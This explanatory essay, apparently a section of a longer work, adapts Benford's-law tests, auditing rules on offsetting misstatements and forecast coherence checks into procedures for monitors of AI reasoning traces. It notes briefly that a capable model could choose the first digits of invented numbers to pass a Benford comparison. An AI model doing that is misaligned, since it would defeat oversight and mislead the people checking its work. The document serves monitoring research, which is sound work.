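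P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d).

| First digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 30.1% | 17.6% | 12.5% | 9.7% | 7.9% | 6.7% | 5.8% | 5.1% | 4.6% |

The astronomer Simon Newcomb noticed the pattern in 1881 because the early pages of logarithm books were more worn than the later ones. The physicist Frank Benford tested it in 1938 on 20 collections of numbers, including river areas, city populations and death rates.

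### When numbers should follow the law

Steady growth shows where the pattern comes from. If a company's sales start at $1 million and grow by 10 percent a year, they take 7.3 years to reach $2 million but only 1.1 years to go from $9 million to $10 million. The climb from $1 million to $10 million takes 24.2 years, so the sales figure starts with a 1 for 30 percent of that time, and the same proportion holds from $10 million to $100 million.

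Benford's law fits numbers that spread smoothly over several powers of ten. It doesn't fit the heights of adults in centimetres, which nearly all start with 1, or prices that shops set just below a round number.

A poor fit can therefore mean that the law never applied. Eutsler, Norris and Wozniak used it in 2023 to judge the reliability of COVID-19 death counts from US counties. Cano-Rodríguez (2025), in *How Much Is Too Much?*, recalculated their results and found that the counts as a whole fit the law worse than numbers whose first digits are all equally common. Many counties probably had too few deaths for their counts to spread over enough powers of ten, which is a more likely explanation than practically every count being false.

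The law also holds when the units change. If a set of amounts in dollars follows it, so do the same amounts in yen, because multiplying every number by the same factor only shifts them by the same distance on a logarithmic scale.

### A score for company accounts

Amiram, Bozanic and Rouen (2015), in *Financial statement errors*, turned the comparison into a score for one company's accounts in one year. Let O_d be the share of numbers in the accounts that start with d. The financial statement divergence (FSD) score is the average gap between these shares and the law:

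FSD = (|O₁ − P(1)| + |O₂ − P(2)| + … + |O₉ − P(9)|) / 9.

Here is the calculation for an invented company with 100 numbers in its accounts:

| First digit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the accounts | 25 | 20 | 10 | 12 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Gap, in percentage points | 5.1 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.4 |

The gaps add up to 17.0 points. Dividing by nine gives 1.9 points, or a score of 0.019.

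Amiram and colleagues scored the accounts of US public companies from 2001 to 2011, using the balance sheet, the income statement and the cash flow statement. The average set of accounts had 125 numbers and a score of about 0.030. For 86 percent of the accounts, a significance test found no clear departure from the law. (In an earlier summary, *A New Tool to Detect Financial Reporting Irregularities*, Amiram, Rouen and Bozanic gave the figure as 84 percent.)

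The paper's best evidence comes from companies that later corrected their accounts. The corrected numbers followed Benford's law more closely than the original ones. Both sets describe the same company in the same year, so differences between industries or periods can't explain the change.

Amiram and colleagues also looked at companies that faced SEC enforcement. In the two years before the SEC acted, these companies' scores were higher than other companies', then dropped sharply in the year it acted. They think that the SEC pursues only the worst cases, and only once a company can't manipulate its numbers any further. If so, the score could serve as an early warning.

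### Compared with simpler warnings

A difference between averages doesn't show that the FSD score is good at identifying individual companies, or that it beats other methods. In *Compared to What?*, Walker (2022) compared it with the F-Score, a seven-variable formula that Dechow, Ge and colleagues built from the SEC's enforcement cases, and with a plain ranking of companies by sales growth. Walker concluded that the FSD score predicts misstatements less well than either, and that it isn't a meaningful early warning next to them. This mattered in practice because a data company was selling a similar measure to the accounting industry.

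Walker's doctoral thesis, *Machine Learning and Corporate Fraud Detection* (2021), shows how hard the task is for any model. Of the 112,113 company-years in its data, 939 (0.84 percent) had an enforcement case. A warning sign that is twice as common in those years as in the others raises the chance of a case from 0.8 percent to only 1.7 percent.

For each year from 1993 to 2012, Walker ranked the companies by each model's score and counted the enforcement cases in the top 1 percent, about 38 companies. In years when a model caught any cases, it usually caught only one or two. Over the 20 years, a regularly updated version of the F-Score formula caught more cases than every other model, including the same formula with the FSD score added. A handful of cases could have changed the order of the models, but there is no sign here that first digits helped.

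### Do honest accounts follow the law?

The FSD score also depends on the assumptions that accounts without errors follow the law and that errors push them away from it. Cano-Rodríguez, Núñez-Nickel and Licerán-Gutiérrez (2025) tested both in *Divergence from Benford's law fails to measure financial statement accuracy*.

Researchers found that company accounts follow Benford's law much less closely than earlier work had reported. Error-free accounts could still follow the law, but only if an exceptionally high proportion of companies had errors in many of their figures.

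The evidence didn't support the second assumption either. Groups of companies expected to have less reliable accounts didn't have higher scores. In simulations, manipulation could raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the original score. If a company's honest numbers fit Benford's law badly, a false number can supply an underrepresented digit and improve the fit.

*How Much Is Too Much?* explains that the original study found so much conformity because a significance test on only 125 numbers misses large departures from the law. If someone took accounts that follow the law and replaced some of the numbers with others in which every first digit is equally common, they would have to replace more than a third before the average result reached the cutoff that Amiram and colleagues used.

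On the same scale, the average score of 0.030 corresponds to replacing about 35 percent of the numbers. This doesn't mean that 35 percent are false, because the calculation treats the numbers as independent, and accounts repeat some of them. Net income, for example, appears in both the income statement and the cash flow statement. Repeats leave fewer separate numbers, which raises the average score even when none of the numbers are invented.

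Amiram, Bozanic and Rouen don't seem to have published a reply to either critique. The Benford Online Bibliography's list of works citing Walker's paper, which may be incomplete, includes none with Amiram or Bozanic as first author. The restatement result is therefore still evidence that corrections improve the fit on average, but it is much weaker evidence that a high score in one company's accounts means something is wrong.

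### Why offsetting errors get through

The score uses only the first digit of each number, so it can't register whether two errors cancel. Suppose the invented company shifts $5 million from one reserve to another, which leaves its profit unchanged. What happens to its score of 0.019 depends on which reserves it chose:

| Reserve overstated | Reserve understated | First digits before | First digits after | New score |
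|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12 million to $17 million | $38 million to $33 million | 1 and 3 | 1 and 3 | 0.019 |
| $38 million to $43 million | $14 million to $9 million | 3 and 1 | 4 and 9 | 0.023 |
| $9 million to $14 million | $21 million to $16 million | 9 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 0.014 |

In the last row, two false numbers make the accounts look more natural.

The effect is also small. Changing one number out of n lowers one digit's share and raises another's by 1/n each, so it moves the score by at most 2/(9n). A pair of changes moves it by at most 4/(9n), which is 0.0044 for 100 numbers. The limit is the same whether the errors are $5 million or $5 billion.

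Errors that cancel in a multiplication can be even harder to find, because numbers that follow Benford's law still follow it after multiplication by a constant. Suppose a model estimates electricity use for thousands of regions, and always doubles the vehicle count and halves the energy per charge. If the true vehicle counts follow the law, the doubled counts do too, so the score stays the same apart from small chance variation, even though every vehicle count is wrong.

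The method is better suited to large sets of invented figures. People who make up numbers without knowing the law may spread the first digits too evenly, and with enough such numbers this will be visible in the digit counts.

### How many numbers the test needs

Even numbers drawn straight from the law don't match it exactly. In a sample of n independent numbers, the share that starts with d varies around P(d) with a standard deviation of

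√(P(d) × (1 − P(d)) / n).

For a roughly normal distribution, the average absolute gap is √(2/π), or about 0.80, times the standard deviation. Averaging this over the nine digits gives an expected score of about

0.235 / √n.

For 100 numbers that is 0.0235, so the invented company's score of 0.019 is slightly better than chance alone would typically produce.

The next table adds the share of invented numbers that a sample would need before the test could be expected to find anything. It assumes that the invented numbers have evenly spread first digits. Cano-Rodríguez shows that if a share f of the numbers is of this kind, the chi-squared statistic, a standard measure of departure from expected counts, averages

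0.4017 × (n − 1) × f² + 3.6153 × f + 8.

The departure is significant at the 5 percent level when the statistic exceeds about 15.5. Solving for f gives the last column.

| Numbers in the sample | Average score when all follow the law | Share of evenly spread numbers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.043 | 66% |
| 125 | 0.021 | 35% |
| 1,000 | 0.007 | 13% |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 4% |

Fixed cutoffs ignore this problem. Under a popular rule by the accountant Mark Nigrini, data with a score above 0.015 don't conform to the law. Yet sets of 125 numbers that do follow the law score 0.021 on average. When Cano-Rodríguez reworked a study of trading in NFTs, a type of digital collectible, two datasets departed from the law as much as if 8.2 and 8.6 percent of their numbers had been replaced. Nigrini's rule had put the first in its best category and the second in its worst.

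One reasoning trace is too short for the test. In a trace with 30 different numbers, about 20 would have to be invented for the test to detect them, and a reader would probably notice something wrong before that. Pooling thousands of traces could supply enough numbers to detect a much smaller share, but the result wouldn't show which traces contain the invented numbers.

In large pools, even harmless departures from the law become statistically significant. With 100,000 numbers, replacing about 1.4 percent of them is enough to produce a significant result. A tester also has to leave out numbers copied from the question and count each repeated value once, or the pool will contain fewer independent numbers than it appears to.

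### The digits that language models write

Numbers invented by language models may have natural first digits, contrary to the usual expectation for invented numbers, because models learn from text full of real numbers and can pick up the pattern from it. *Benford's Curse* (Shao, Lu and Yang, 2025) found that the digits in a large public collection of training text closely follow Benford's law.

They then built seven kinds of arithmetic task, including division, simple equations and finding the next number in a sequence. They chose the questions so that all ten digits appear equally often in the correct answers. An unbiased model should therefore write each digit about 10 percent of the time.

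All six open models tested wrote too many small digits. In answers from Mistral-7B, the digit 1 often made up more than 12 percent of the digits, and 8 and 9 were much too rare. The first wrong digit in each incorrect answer was even more likely to be small, and the distribution of these digits came close to Benford's law.

The bias can affect very simple steps. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B had to double the last number in a list that ended in 1.81 and 8.26, but it chose 1.81. When another list ended in 1.05, it chose correctly.

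To test whether the bias causes errors, the researchers switched off the 0.01 percent of neurons most strongly tied to the digit 1 whenever the model was about to write a digit. In Qwen2.5-7B, this corrected 3.5 to 5.1 percent of the answers on four kinds of task. But it also made some correct answers wrong, and overall accuracy changed by only −0.8 to +1.3 percentage points. The corrected answers suggest the bias contributes to some mistakes, though disturbing other neurons might also correct some answers and make others wrong.

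If models behave this way when they invent a quantity, invented numbers could pass a Benford test more easily than correct ones. The experiment doesn't establish this, because it counted every digit in the answers instead of only the first, and it used arithmetic questions, not estimates. The models were also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Shao and colleagues leave open whether larger ones have the same bias.

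### A baseline from checked traces

Honest traces can also depart from the law for ordinary reasons. One is rounding. Suppose a model's estimates follow Benford's law exactly, but it rounds each one to a single significant figure, as people often do with rough estimates. Values from 0.95 to 1.5 become 1, and values from 1.5 to 2.5 become 2. The share that starts with 1 falls from 30.1 percent to

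log₁₀(1.5 / 0.95) = 19.8 percent,

and the share that starts with 2 rises from 17.6 percent to

log₁₀(2.5 / 1.5) = 22.2 percent.

The score over all nine digits is 0.023, about three times what chance would produce with 1,000 numbers, even though the model hasn't invented anything.

A better comparison would therefore use the model's own traces. This is an inference from the accounting and arithmetic results, and it would work roughly like this:

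1. Collect traces whose numbers someone has checked against reliable sources, and count the first digits.
2. Sort the numbers by what they measure. Vehicle counts for towns and countries spread over several powers of ten, but the energy in one charge doesn't, so its first digits follow a different pattern.
3. Count the first digits in unchecked traces on similar questions, and calculate the average gap between the two sets of shares.

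The expected gap is larger than before because chance now affects both sets. If each set contains n independent numbers with first digits close to Benford's law, the expected gap between honest traces is about √2 × 0.235/√n, or 0.0105 when n is 1,000.

Both sets should come from the same model with the same settings. The temperature setting may matter because it controls how randomly the model chooses each word or digit. *Deterministic or probabilistic?* (2025), a study of language models as random number generators, charts the numbers that GPT-4o-mini picks between 1 and 100 at different temperatures.

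The checked traces should also be about as difficult as the unchecked ones. Well-documented numbers are the easiest to check, and a model may write those from memory. It has to estimate less familiar quantities, so it may round more, and the distribution of its first digits could change without any dishonesty.

A capable model could also defeat the comparison on purpose, because Benford's law is well known and the model can choose the first digits of its invented numbers to match it.

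## Auditing rules against netting errors

Counting digits can't show whether two false numbers offset each other, but auditors often find such pairs by other means and then have to decide whether the company must correct them. The case of Waste Management, a US rubbish-collection company, shows what can happen if auditors let the errors stand. *Offsetting Misstatements* (Messier and Schmidt, 2018) quotes a complaint in which the SEC, the US securities regulator, accused the company's managers of secretly using one-time gains on assets to erase about $490 million of expenses and old errors. The SEC also sanctioned the company's auditor, Arthur Andersen.

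### Each error first, then all of them

US guidance on netting errors starts from materiality. Under the SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), an error is material if a reasonable person would probably consider it important. The bulletin states the views of the SEC's staff and isn't a formal rule.

SEC Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99 considers a company whose errors together overstate profit by 4 percent. Managers and the auditor want to ignore the errors because no item is wrong by more than 5 percent. The SEC staff accept 5 percent as a rough first test, but not as the only one. A smaller error can still be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a missed forecast or earns the managers a bonus.

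When there are several errors, the company and its auditor should first judge each one separately. If one is material by itself, no other error can make up for it. The staff's example is a company that overstates its revenue and expenses by the same amount. With invented numbers, suppose revenue is $1,000 million and expenses are $900 million, and the company adds $100 million to both. Profit is still $100 million, but its revenue looks 10 percent larger than it is.

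They should then judge all the errors together, including their effect on each subtotal. This second check catches errors that are too small to matter separately but add up.

The staff also advise particular care before offsetting an error in an estimate against an error in something measurable. Suppose invoices prove that a company has recorded $5 million of sales that never happened. It has also set aside $35 million for warranty repairs, when the auditor's best estimate is $30 million and anything from $20 million to $40 million is reasonable. On the best estimate, the two errors cancel. But the reserve may not be too high. If the repairs end up costing $40 million, it was $5 million too low, and with the false sales included, profit is $10 million too high.

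Messier and Schmidt point out that the bulletin gives no guidance on offsetting one estimate against another. Both errors in the distorted vehicle estimate are errors in estimated figures, so the bulletin gives no guidance on offsetting them.

### An error that grows by $20 a year

Errors can also build up over time. In the SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* (2006), a company overstates a liability by $20 a year for five years. Companies had been measuring such errors in two ways:

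- The rollover method counts only the part of the error that arose this year, which is $20.
- The iron curtain method counts the whole error in the liability at the end of the year, which is $100.

With an invented materiality threshold of $50, the rollover method never flags the error, however large the liability grows, while the iron curtain method flags it in the third year, when the error reaches $60.

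The iron curtain method, by contrast, can miss an error in the current year's profit. If the company quietly corrects the whole liability in the fifth year, the closing balance is right and the method shows no error. But the correction also removes $80 of expenses that belonged to earlier years, so the fifth year's profit is $80 too high. The staff therefore want companies to calculate both figures and correct the accounts if either is material.

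In the bulletin's other example, two errors partly offset each other. A company recorded $110 of this year's revenue last year, and $50 of next year's revenue this year. This year's revenue is therefore $60 too low, and the amount customers owe at year-end is $50 too high. If the company removes only the $50, the revenue shortfall grows to $110. When checking a reasoning trace, it is useful to know that correcting one of two offsetting errors can make a total less accurate.

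Nelson, Smith and Palmrose (2005) had already shown in an experiment that the choice of method affects auditors' decisions. They gave auditors a summary of errors in one of the two formats, and the auditors were more likely to require a correction when the format made the error look larger.

### Late corrections and estimates that lean one way

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for audits of US public companies. Its *AS 2810*, adopted in 2010 and amended since, covers how auditors evaluate the errors they find. The PCAOB's *All Auditor Updates* (2026) lists no change to the standard between mid-August and mid-November 2026.

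Auditors have to keep a list of every error that isn't clearly trivial and judge whether the uncorrected ones are material, individually or together. They can't assume an error is a one-off. The standard lists individually significant errors that offset each other as a factor to consider, but it doesn't ban netting outright.

The standard also covers what managers do after they hear about an error. Suppose an auditor finds $10 million of missing expenses, and a week later the managers find $10 million of missing revenue, which restores the original profit. The new entry may be correct, but the auditor still has to find out why nobody noticed the missing revenue before, reconsider the managers' honesty and the risk of fraud, and look for further errors. The same part of the standard warns about managers who correct only the errors that suit them.

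Estimates need a separate rule because a reasonable estimate usually doesn't count as an error, even if the auditor would have chosen a different number. The $35 million warranty reserve is within the reasonable range, so under AS 2810 it ordinarily wouldn't count as a second error that could offset the false sales.

Managers can choose any estimate within a reasonable range. Suppose a company sets each of four reserves $4 million below the auditor's best estimate, but still within the auditor's reasonable range. None of the four is an error, but together they make profit $16 million higher than the auditor's best estimates would. When estimates lean one way like this, the auditor has to consider whether the managers are biased.

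The auditor also has to look for swings between years. If the same four reserves were each $4 million above the best estimate last year, this year's profit is $32 million higher than it would have been with the best estimates in both years. Managers could use such a swing to cover up a bad year.

Offsetting estimates can escape the first of these checks. If two reserves are $4 million too high and two are $4 million too low, they show no overall bias towards higher or lower profit. The auditor would need another reason to suspect them, such as the tax incentives that affect insurers' reserves.

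### How well auditors follow the rules

Messier and Schmidt ran the first experiment on offsetting errors, with 143 experienced German auditors. Each auditor read about an invented company with two errors in estimated values. Each error alone was well above €400,000, the threshold for the accounts as a whole, but together they changed profit by only about €120,000. Some auditors also read that the company was one of their firm's biggest clients, that its managers would lose a bonus if they corrected the errors, and that its finance chief was pressing them to let the matter go.

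The table gives the share of auditors who required the company to correct both errors in full:

| | No pressure | Pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in different accounts | 95.7% (22 of 23) | 73.9% (17 of 23) |
| Errors in the same account | 68.0% (17 of 25) | 68.0% (17 of 25) |

The lower figures for the same account don't necessarily mean auditors broke the rules, because the international standard allows some offsetting within one account. The drop under pressure is more worrying, but it comes from only five auditors. In a follow-up that kept the pressure but left out the client's importance, 13 of 16 auditors required full correction of errors in different accounts. The difference from 22 of 23 could be due to chance.

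Experience didn't protect auditors from pressure. Each extra year of experience raised the odds of a full correction by 18 percent without pressure but lowered them by 15 percent under pressure. The researchers hadn't predicted this, and the decrease was only 2 percent in the follow-up. They suggest that experience may make auditors better at justifying whichever conclusion they want to reach.

The net amount also influenced decisions. When the errors were in different accounts and the managers applied pressure, 78.3 percent of auditors required corrections large enough to block the bonus if the net effect was smaller, and 91.7 percent did if it was larger. Each error was material by itself in both versions, so an auditor who judged the errors separately should have required corrections either way.

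*The resolution of audit-detected misstatements* (Ruhnke and Schmidt, 2019) studied corrections proposed by a large German audit firm and found that offsetting effects on profit were a key factor in whether auditors insisted on them.

Inspection results are less informative about netting. Inspectors examined parts of 780 audits and found serious deficiencies in 23 percent, down from 38 percent the year before (Jha, 2026, *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*). For the four biggest US firms, the rate fell from 20 to 8 percent. A serious deficiency means the auditor didn't have enough evidence for its opinion, but the accounts may still have been right. The Center for Audit Quality, an industry body, counts one later restatement among 312 audits reviewed in 2025.

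The improvement in inspection results may not be real. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) argues that a laxer regulator could plausibly explain it, since the government had replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget. Outsiders can't settle the question because the inspection process is confidential.

King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026) lists "evaluating audit results", the title of AS 2810, among the three areas with the most deficiencies in 103 audits of brokerage firms. That heading covers the whole standard, so the finding doesn't show how many auditors mishandled offsetting errors. *PCAOB's Latest 'Audit Focus' Explores Challenges of Auditing Accounting Estimates* (Bramwell, 2025) reports that inspectors still find auditors who haven't identified the main assumptions behind an estimate.

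Auditors may also start from the managers' number and look mainly for evidence that supports it. The PCAOB raised this risk in the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on Auditing Accounting Estimates* (2019). The physics monitors had a similar problem when they received the certified answer.

### A procedure for reasoning traces

The auditing rules suggest the following procedure for a monitor and the overseer who uses it. No one seems to have tested the whole procedure on AI text. The physics study tested part of the first step by recording a blind verdict before revealing the answer.

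1. List every false step before looking at the answer key, including steps that the model later repaired. For each, record the right value and its source. The monitor can add comments after seeing the key, but can't delete anything from the list.
2. Correct each error alone, leave the rest of the trace unchanged and recalculate the total.
3. Correct all the errors together and recalculate the total and any subtotals.
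4. Compare the result with the answer key. If the key is reliable and the corrected total no longer matches it, the trace contains another error or one of the corrections is wrong.
5. If the model offers a correction of its own that brings back the original answer, check that correction against an outside source and reread the other steps.

For the distorted vehicle estimate, the second and third steps give these totals:

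| Values corrected | Vehicles | Charges per year | kWh per charge | Total, million kWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 50 | 10 | 500 |
| Vehicles only | 500,000 | 50 | 10 | 250 |
| kWh per charge only | 1,000,000 | 50 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Both | 500,000 | 50 | 20 | 500 |

Each error alone would change the total by a factor of two, so neither is harmless, even though together they cancel out. The subtotal for charging sessions is still wrong, at 50 million instead of 25 million.

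The fourth step is useful when the monitor has found only one error. Suppose it finds only the doubled vehicle count. Correcting that count gives a total of 250 million kWh, half the known figure, so some other number must be too low by a factor of two, and the monitor can look for it.

The fifth step applies when someone tells the model about the vehicle count and asks it to try again. The model might correctly raise the energy per charge from 10 to 20 kWh, or wrongly raise the number of charges from 50 to 100. Either change brings the total back to 500 million, so the total can't show whether the model made the correct one.

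An auditor would ask the managers why they hadn't noticed the problem earlier. A model can answer that question too, but its explanation may not describe what produced the change. A better check is to give the corrected vehicle count to several fresh copies of the model that haven't seen the total, and ask each for the energy per charge. If they mostly answer about 20 kWh, the model could have reached that correction without working backwards from the total.

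### When a false step is material

An overseer also needs a way to decide which errors on the list matter. One possible test, adapted from the accounting rules, treats a false step as material if any of these is true:

- **It is load-bearing.** For an estimate, this means that correcting the step alone moves the total by more than the user can tolerate.
- **Someone is likely to reuse it.** A planner who needs the vehicle count has no use for an error elsewhere that offsets it.
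- **It is wrong in the direction of an incentive.** If a region qualifies for a grant above 800,000 vehicles, a count of 810,000 deserves attention when the true figure is 790,000, even though the error is only 2.5 percent.

The last condition matches the SEC staff's concern about errors that earn managers a bonus. As with insurers' reserves, the overseer should write down the likely incentives before looking at the errors.

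### The objection about harmless slips

This procedure would list many harmless slips. In the physics study, only 2 of the 24 flawed traces that reached the right answer had a false step that the answer depended on.

Auditors separate the errors they record from the errors they act on. They can set an amount below which errors are clearly trivial and leave those unrecorded, as long as such errors couldn't matter even when added together. If they aren't sure an error is trivial, they have to record it. The SEC staff likewise don't treat insignificant errors from routine processes as deliberate manipulation. An overseer of reasoning traces could record every error but investigate only the material ones.

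Under the materiality test, most of the physics errors would not count unless someone planned to reuse the affected values. The doubled Jacobi factor would count, because correcting only one copy would give the formula the wrong sign for some inputs.

It does much less to reduce false alarms, which made up most of the average blind monitor's flags on physics traces with correct answers. Requiring the monitor to give the correct value and a source for each flag might remove some of these, but someone still has to check what it gives.

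Small slips should also be reviewed again when they recur. Independent errors partly cancel, but if 100 estimates are all 1 percent too high, their sum is also 1 percent too high. An overseer who discards each slip as trivial would miss the pattern, so the list should cover many traces and record the direction of every error.

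## Estimates and forecasts broken into parts

The auditing procedure requires the correct value of every component, but for an estimate or a forecast, those values may not be recorded anywhere. A Fermi estimate combines rough guesses to reach a quantity that is hard to measure directly, as in the electric-vehicle example. Forecasts can also combine estimates of their parts. For example, the chance that a company applies for approval of a drug and gets it is the chance that it applies multiplied by the chance of approval if it does.

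### How accurate the parts are

Tests of estimation usually score only the total. Liu, Rabat Villarreal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM for Complex Reasoning Task*, gave 556 Fermi problems to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3. If the reference answer is A and the model's answer is A′, the score is

max(0, 1 − ⅓ × |log₁₀(A′/A)|).

An exact answer scores 1, and an answer ten times too high or too low scores ⅔. The best average score was 0.5. The distorted vehicle estimate would score 1.

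Some tests score single quantities. *OpenEstimate* (2025) tested how well that year's leading models could estimate statistics unlikely to appear in their training text. Their estimates were often no better than one based on a few samples from the population. *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025) compared models' conditional probabilities with known values.

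None of these studies scores both the parts and the total of the same estimates, so they can't show how often errors cancel. A forecasting experiment by Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, came close. An AI agent wrote three to five subquestions for each of 500 questions. GPT-5 researched and forecast the subquestions, and Gemini 3 Pro used the results to forecast the original question. Accuracy was measured with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. With the subquestions, the score improved from 0.141 to 0.132, but the paper doesn't report scores for the subforecasts. The gain may also come more from the extra research than from the splitting.

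Splitting a forecast into parts can even make it less accurate. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), a prompt by top human forecasters that used conditional odds ratios lowered the accuracy of models' forecasts. *ForecastBench* (2024) found that models at the time were significantly worse on questions that combined several events.

### Coherence checks

An overseer can test forecasts before anyone knows the outcome by asking related questions and checking whether the probabilities fit together. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, used ten such coherence checks. One requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 1. Another is the multiplication rule from the drug example:

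P(applies) × P(approved if it applies) = P(applies and is approved).

They scored each violation by the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a model gives probability p to an event and q to its opposite, the score is

−2 × log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

The score is zero when p + q = 1. It is about 0.0001 for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.51, and about 0.01 for 0.5 and 0.6. The researchers chose 0.01 as the threshold for failure.

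On questions from forecasting websites, OpenAI's o1-mini failed the check on opposites 58 percent of the time and the multiplication rule 41 percent of the time. Models that violated the multiplication rule more also forecast worse, with a correlation of 0.92 between the violation score and the Brier score. On questions made from news articles, that correlation was 0.71, and the one for the check on opposites was −0.36. Better models may simply be better at both coherence and forecasting. Adjusting GPT-4o mini's forecasts to remove violations made them more coherent on the targeted checks but not reliably more accurate.

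Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, ran a newer test on 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked for the probability that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges. In one case, a model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges but 0.8167 to the two combined. A bettor who buys a third of a unit of each separate range and sells a third of the combined one makes a guaranteed profit of

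(0.8167 − 0.4000 − 0.3833) / 3 ≈ 0.011.

The average guaranteed profit varied about a hundredfold between models, from 0.002 to 0.199. Brier scores varied only from 0.197 to 0.216, though the models ranked similarly on both measures.

In further tests with the open model GPT-OSS-120B, questions that linked two stocks or several days made the forecasts less coherent. So did an unrelated remark that the user's phone battery was at 70 percent. Asking all 14 questions about a stock in a single query removed nearly all the incoherence. A model that is given every part and the total together can make them fit, so coherence within a single trace is weak evidence that its parts are right.

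Training can also make models more coherent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites work in which reinforcement learning on forecasting outcomes reduced consistency violations on Paleka and colleagues' benchmark. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) focuses on making related forecasts consistent without losing accuracy.

### Two coherent forecasts with the same total

Suppose companies seek approval for 60 percent of drugs of a certain kind, and half of the applications succeed. One model forecasts a drug's chance of approval as 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and another forecasts it as 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3. The second model underestimates the chance of an application and overestimates the chance that it succeeds, and the two errors cancel. No coherence check on each model's three numbers can find these errors, because the parts multiply to the total in both forecasts.

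Outcomes can. If an event's true rate is p and the forecast is f, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². The two models then score as follows:

| | True rate | First model's forecast | Second model's forecast | First model's expected score | Second model's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company applies | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Approval if it applies | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
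| Both | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Scoring the total would never separate the models, however many questions resolve, but scoring the first part would do so fairly soon. With n independent questions, the observed share of companies that apply has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / n). The gap between 0.6 and 0.4 equals two standard errors when

n = 4 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.2² = 24.

With 24 questions, the observed gap would still fall below two standard errors about half the time by chance. The overseer needs about 47 questions for an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5 percent significance level.

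The second part resolves only when a company applies. Its gap of 0.25 reaches two standard errors after 16 applications, which takes about 27 questions. Smaller gaps require many more questions. If the true rate is 0.7 and the model forecasts 0.6, the same formula gives 84 questions. Bosse and colleagues also warn that telling such forecasts apart takes many outcomes.

The questions averaged together have to be similar, and the overseer should group them before seeing the outcomes. If the model forecasts 0.4 for every drug, but the true rate is 0.6 for cancer drugs and 0.2 for heart drugs, its errors cancel when averaged over equal numbers of both.

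The parts also have to be on record. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026) describes a system that writes down starting odds and one multiplier for each factor, then calculates the forecast mechanically:

final odds = starting odds × multiplier₁ × multiplier₂ × …

This assumes that the factors are independent given the outcome. A multiplier that is double what it should be can still offset one that is half what it should be, but an overseer can now see both and look for evidence about each.

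### The substitution test

The overseer can check some components without waiting by using the substitution test. This test applies the second step of the auditing procedure, correcting one component alone, with a value from an independent source. In the distorted vehicle estimate, replacing the 10 kWh per charge with a measured 20 kWh doubles the total to a billion kWh.

If a grid operator has metered 500 million kWh, correcting the energy per charge has moved the estimate away from the true total, so the original total was right only because errors cancelled. If nobody knows the true total, the test shows only that the energy per charge was wrong and that the total depends on it.

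The new value must also measure the same thing as the old one. Suppose a trace multiplies 500,000 vehicles by 100 short top-ups a year at 10 kWh each, for a total of 500 million kWh. If the overseer replaces the 10 kWh with the 20 kWh of a full charge, the total doubles even though the trace contained no error.

A trace that fails the test may still reflect honest reasoning, because a trace whose errors cancel by luck also fails. To detect steering, the overseer needs another method, such as the grant experiment.

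### When the new value is uncertain

Independent values have errors of their own. Suppose the metered total is typically wrong by a factor of 1.1 and the overseer has a choice of two sources for the energy per charge, both of which give 20 kWh:

| Source | Typical error | Range, kWh per charge | New total, million kWh | Distance from the metered total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charging records | Factor of 1.2 | 17–24 | 830–1,200 | 3.4 standard errors |
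| A rough guess | Factor of 2 | 10–40 | 500–2,000 | 1.0 standard error |

The last column treats the typical errors as independent standard errors on the logarithmic scale. For the charging records, it is

log 2 / √((log 1.2)² + (log 1.1)²) ≈ 3.4.

If the definitions match, the overseer can conclude from the records that something else in the estimate is wrong. They can't conclude anything from the rough guess, because its range includes the original 10 kWh, so they shouldn't use it to correct the trace or clear it. They could get a better measurement or test a different component that has good data.

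### Asking a second model

Another model is the easiest source of a new value, but it may make the same mistake. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers to 529 Fermi problems from 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. A single answer was within a factor of about three of the correct value on only 12 to 34 percent of the problems, depending on the model.

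They separated the part of each error that a model repeats whenever it gets the same question from the part that varies between attempts. For the typical model, the repeated part made up 90.6 percent of the variation in errors. If ρ is that share, N answers are worth only

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Thirty answers from one model are therefore worth about 1.1. Different models also tended to err on the same questions in the same direction, and thirty answers with the correlation found between models would be worth about 1.65. When copies of a model discussed their answers for three rounds, the spread between them fell by 93 percent but the shared error hardly changed. Agreement between models is therefore poor evidence that a number is right.

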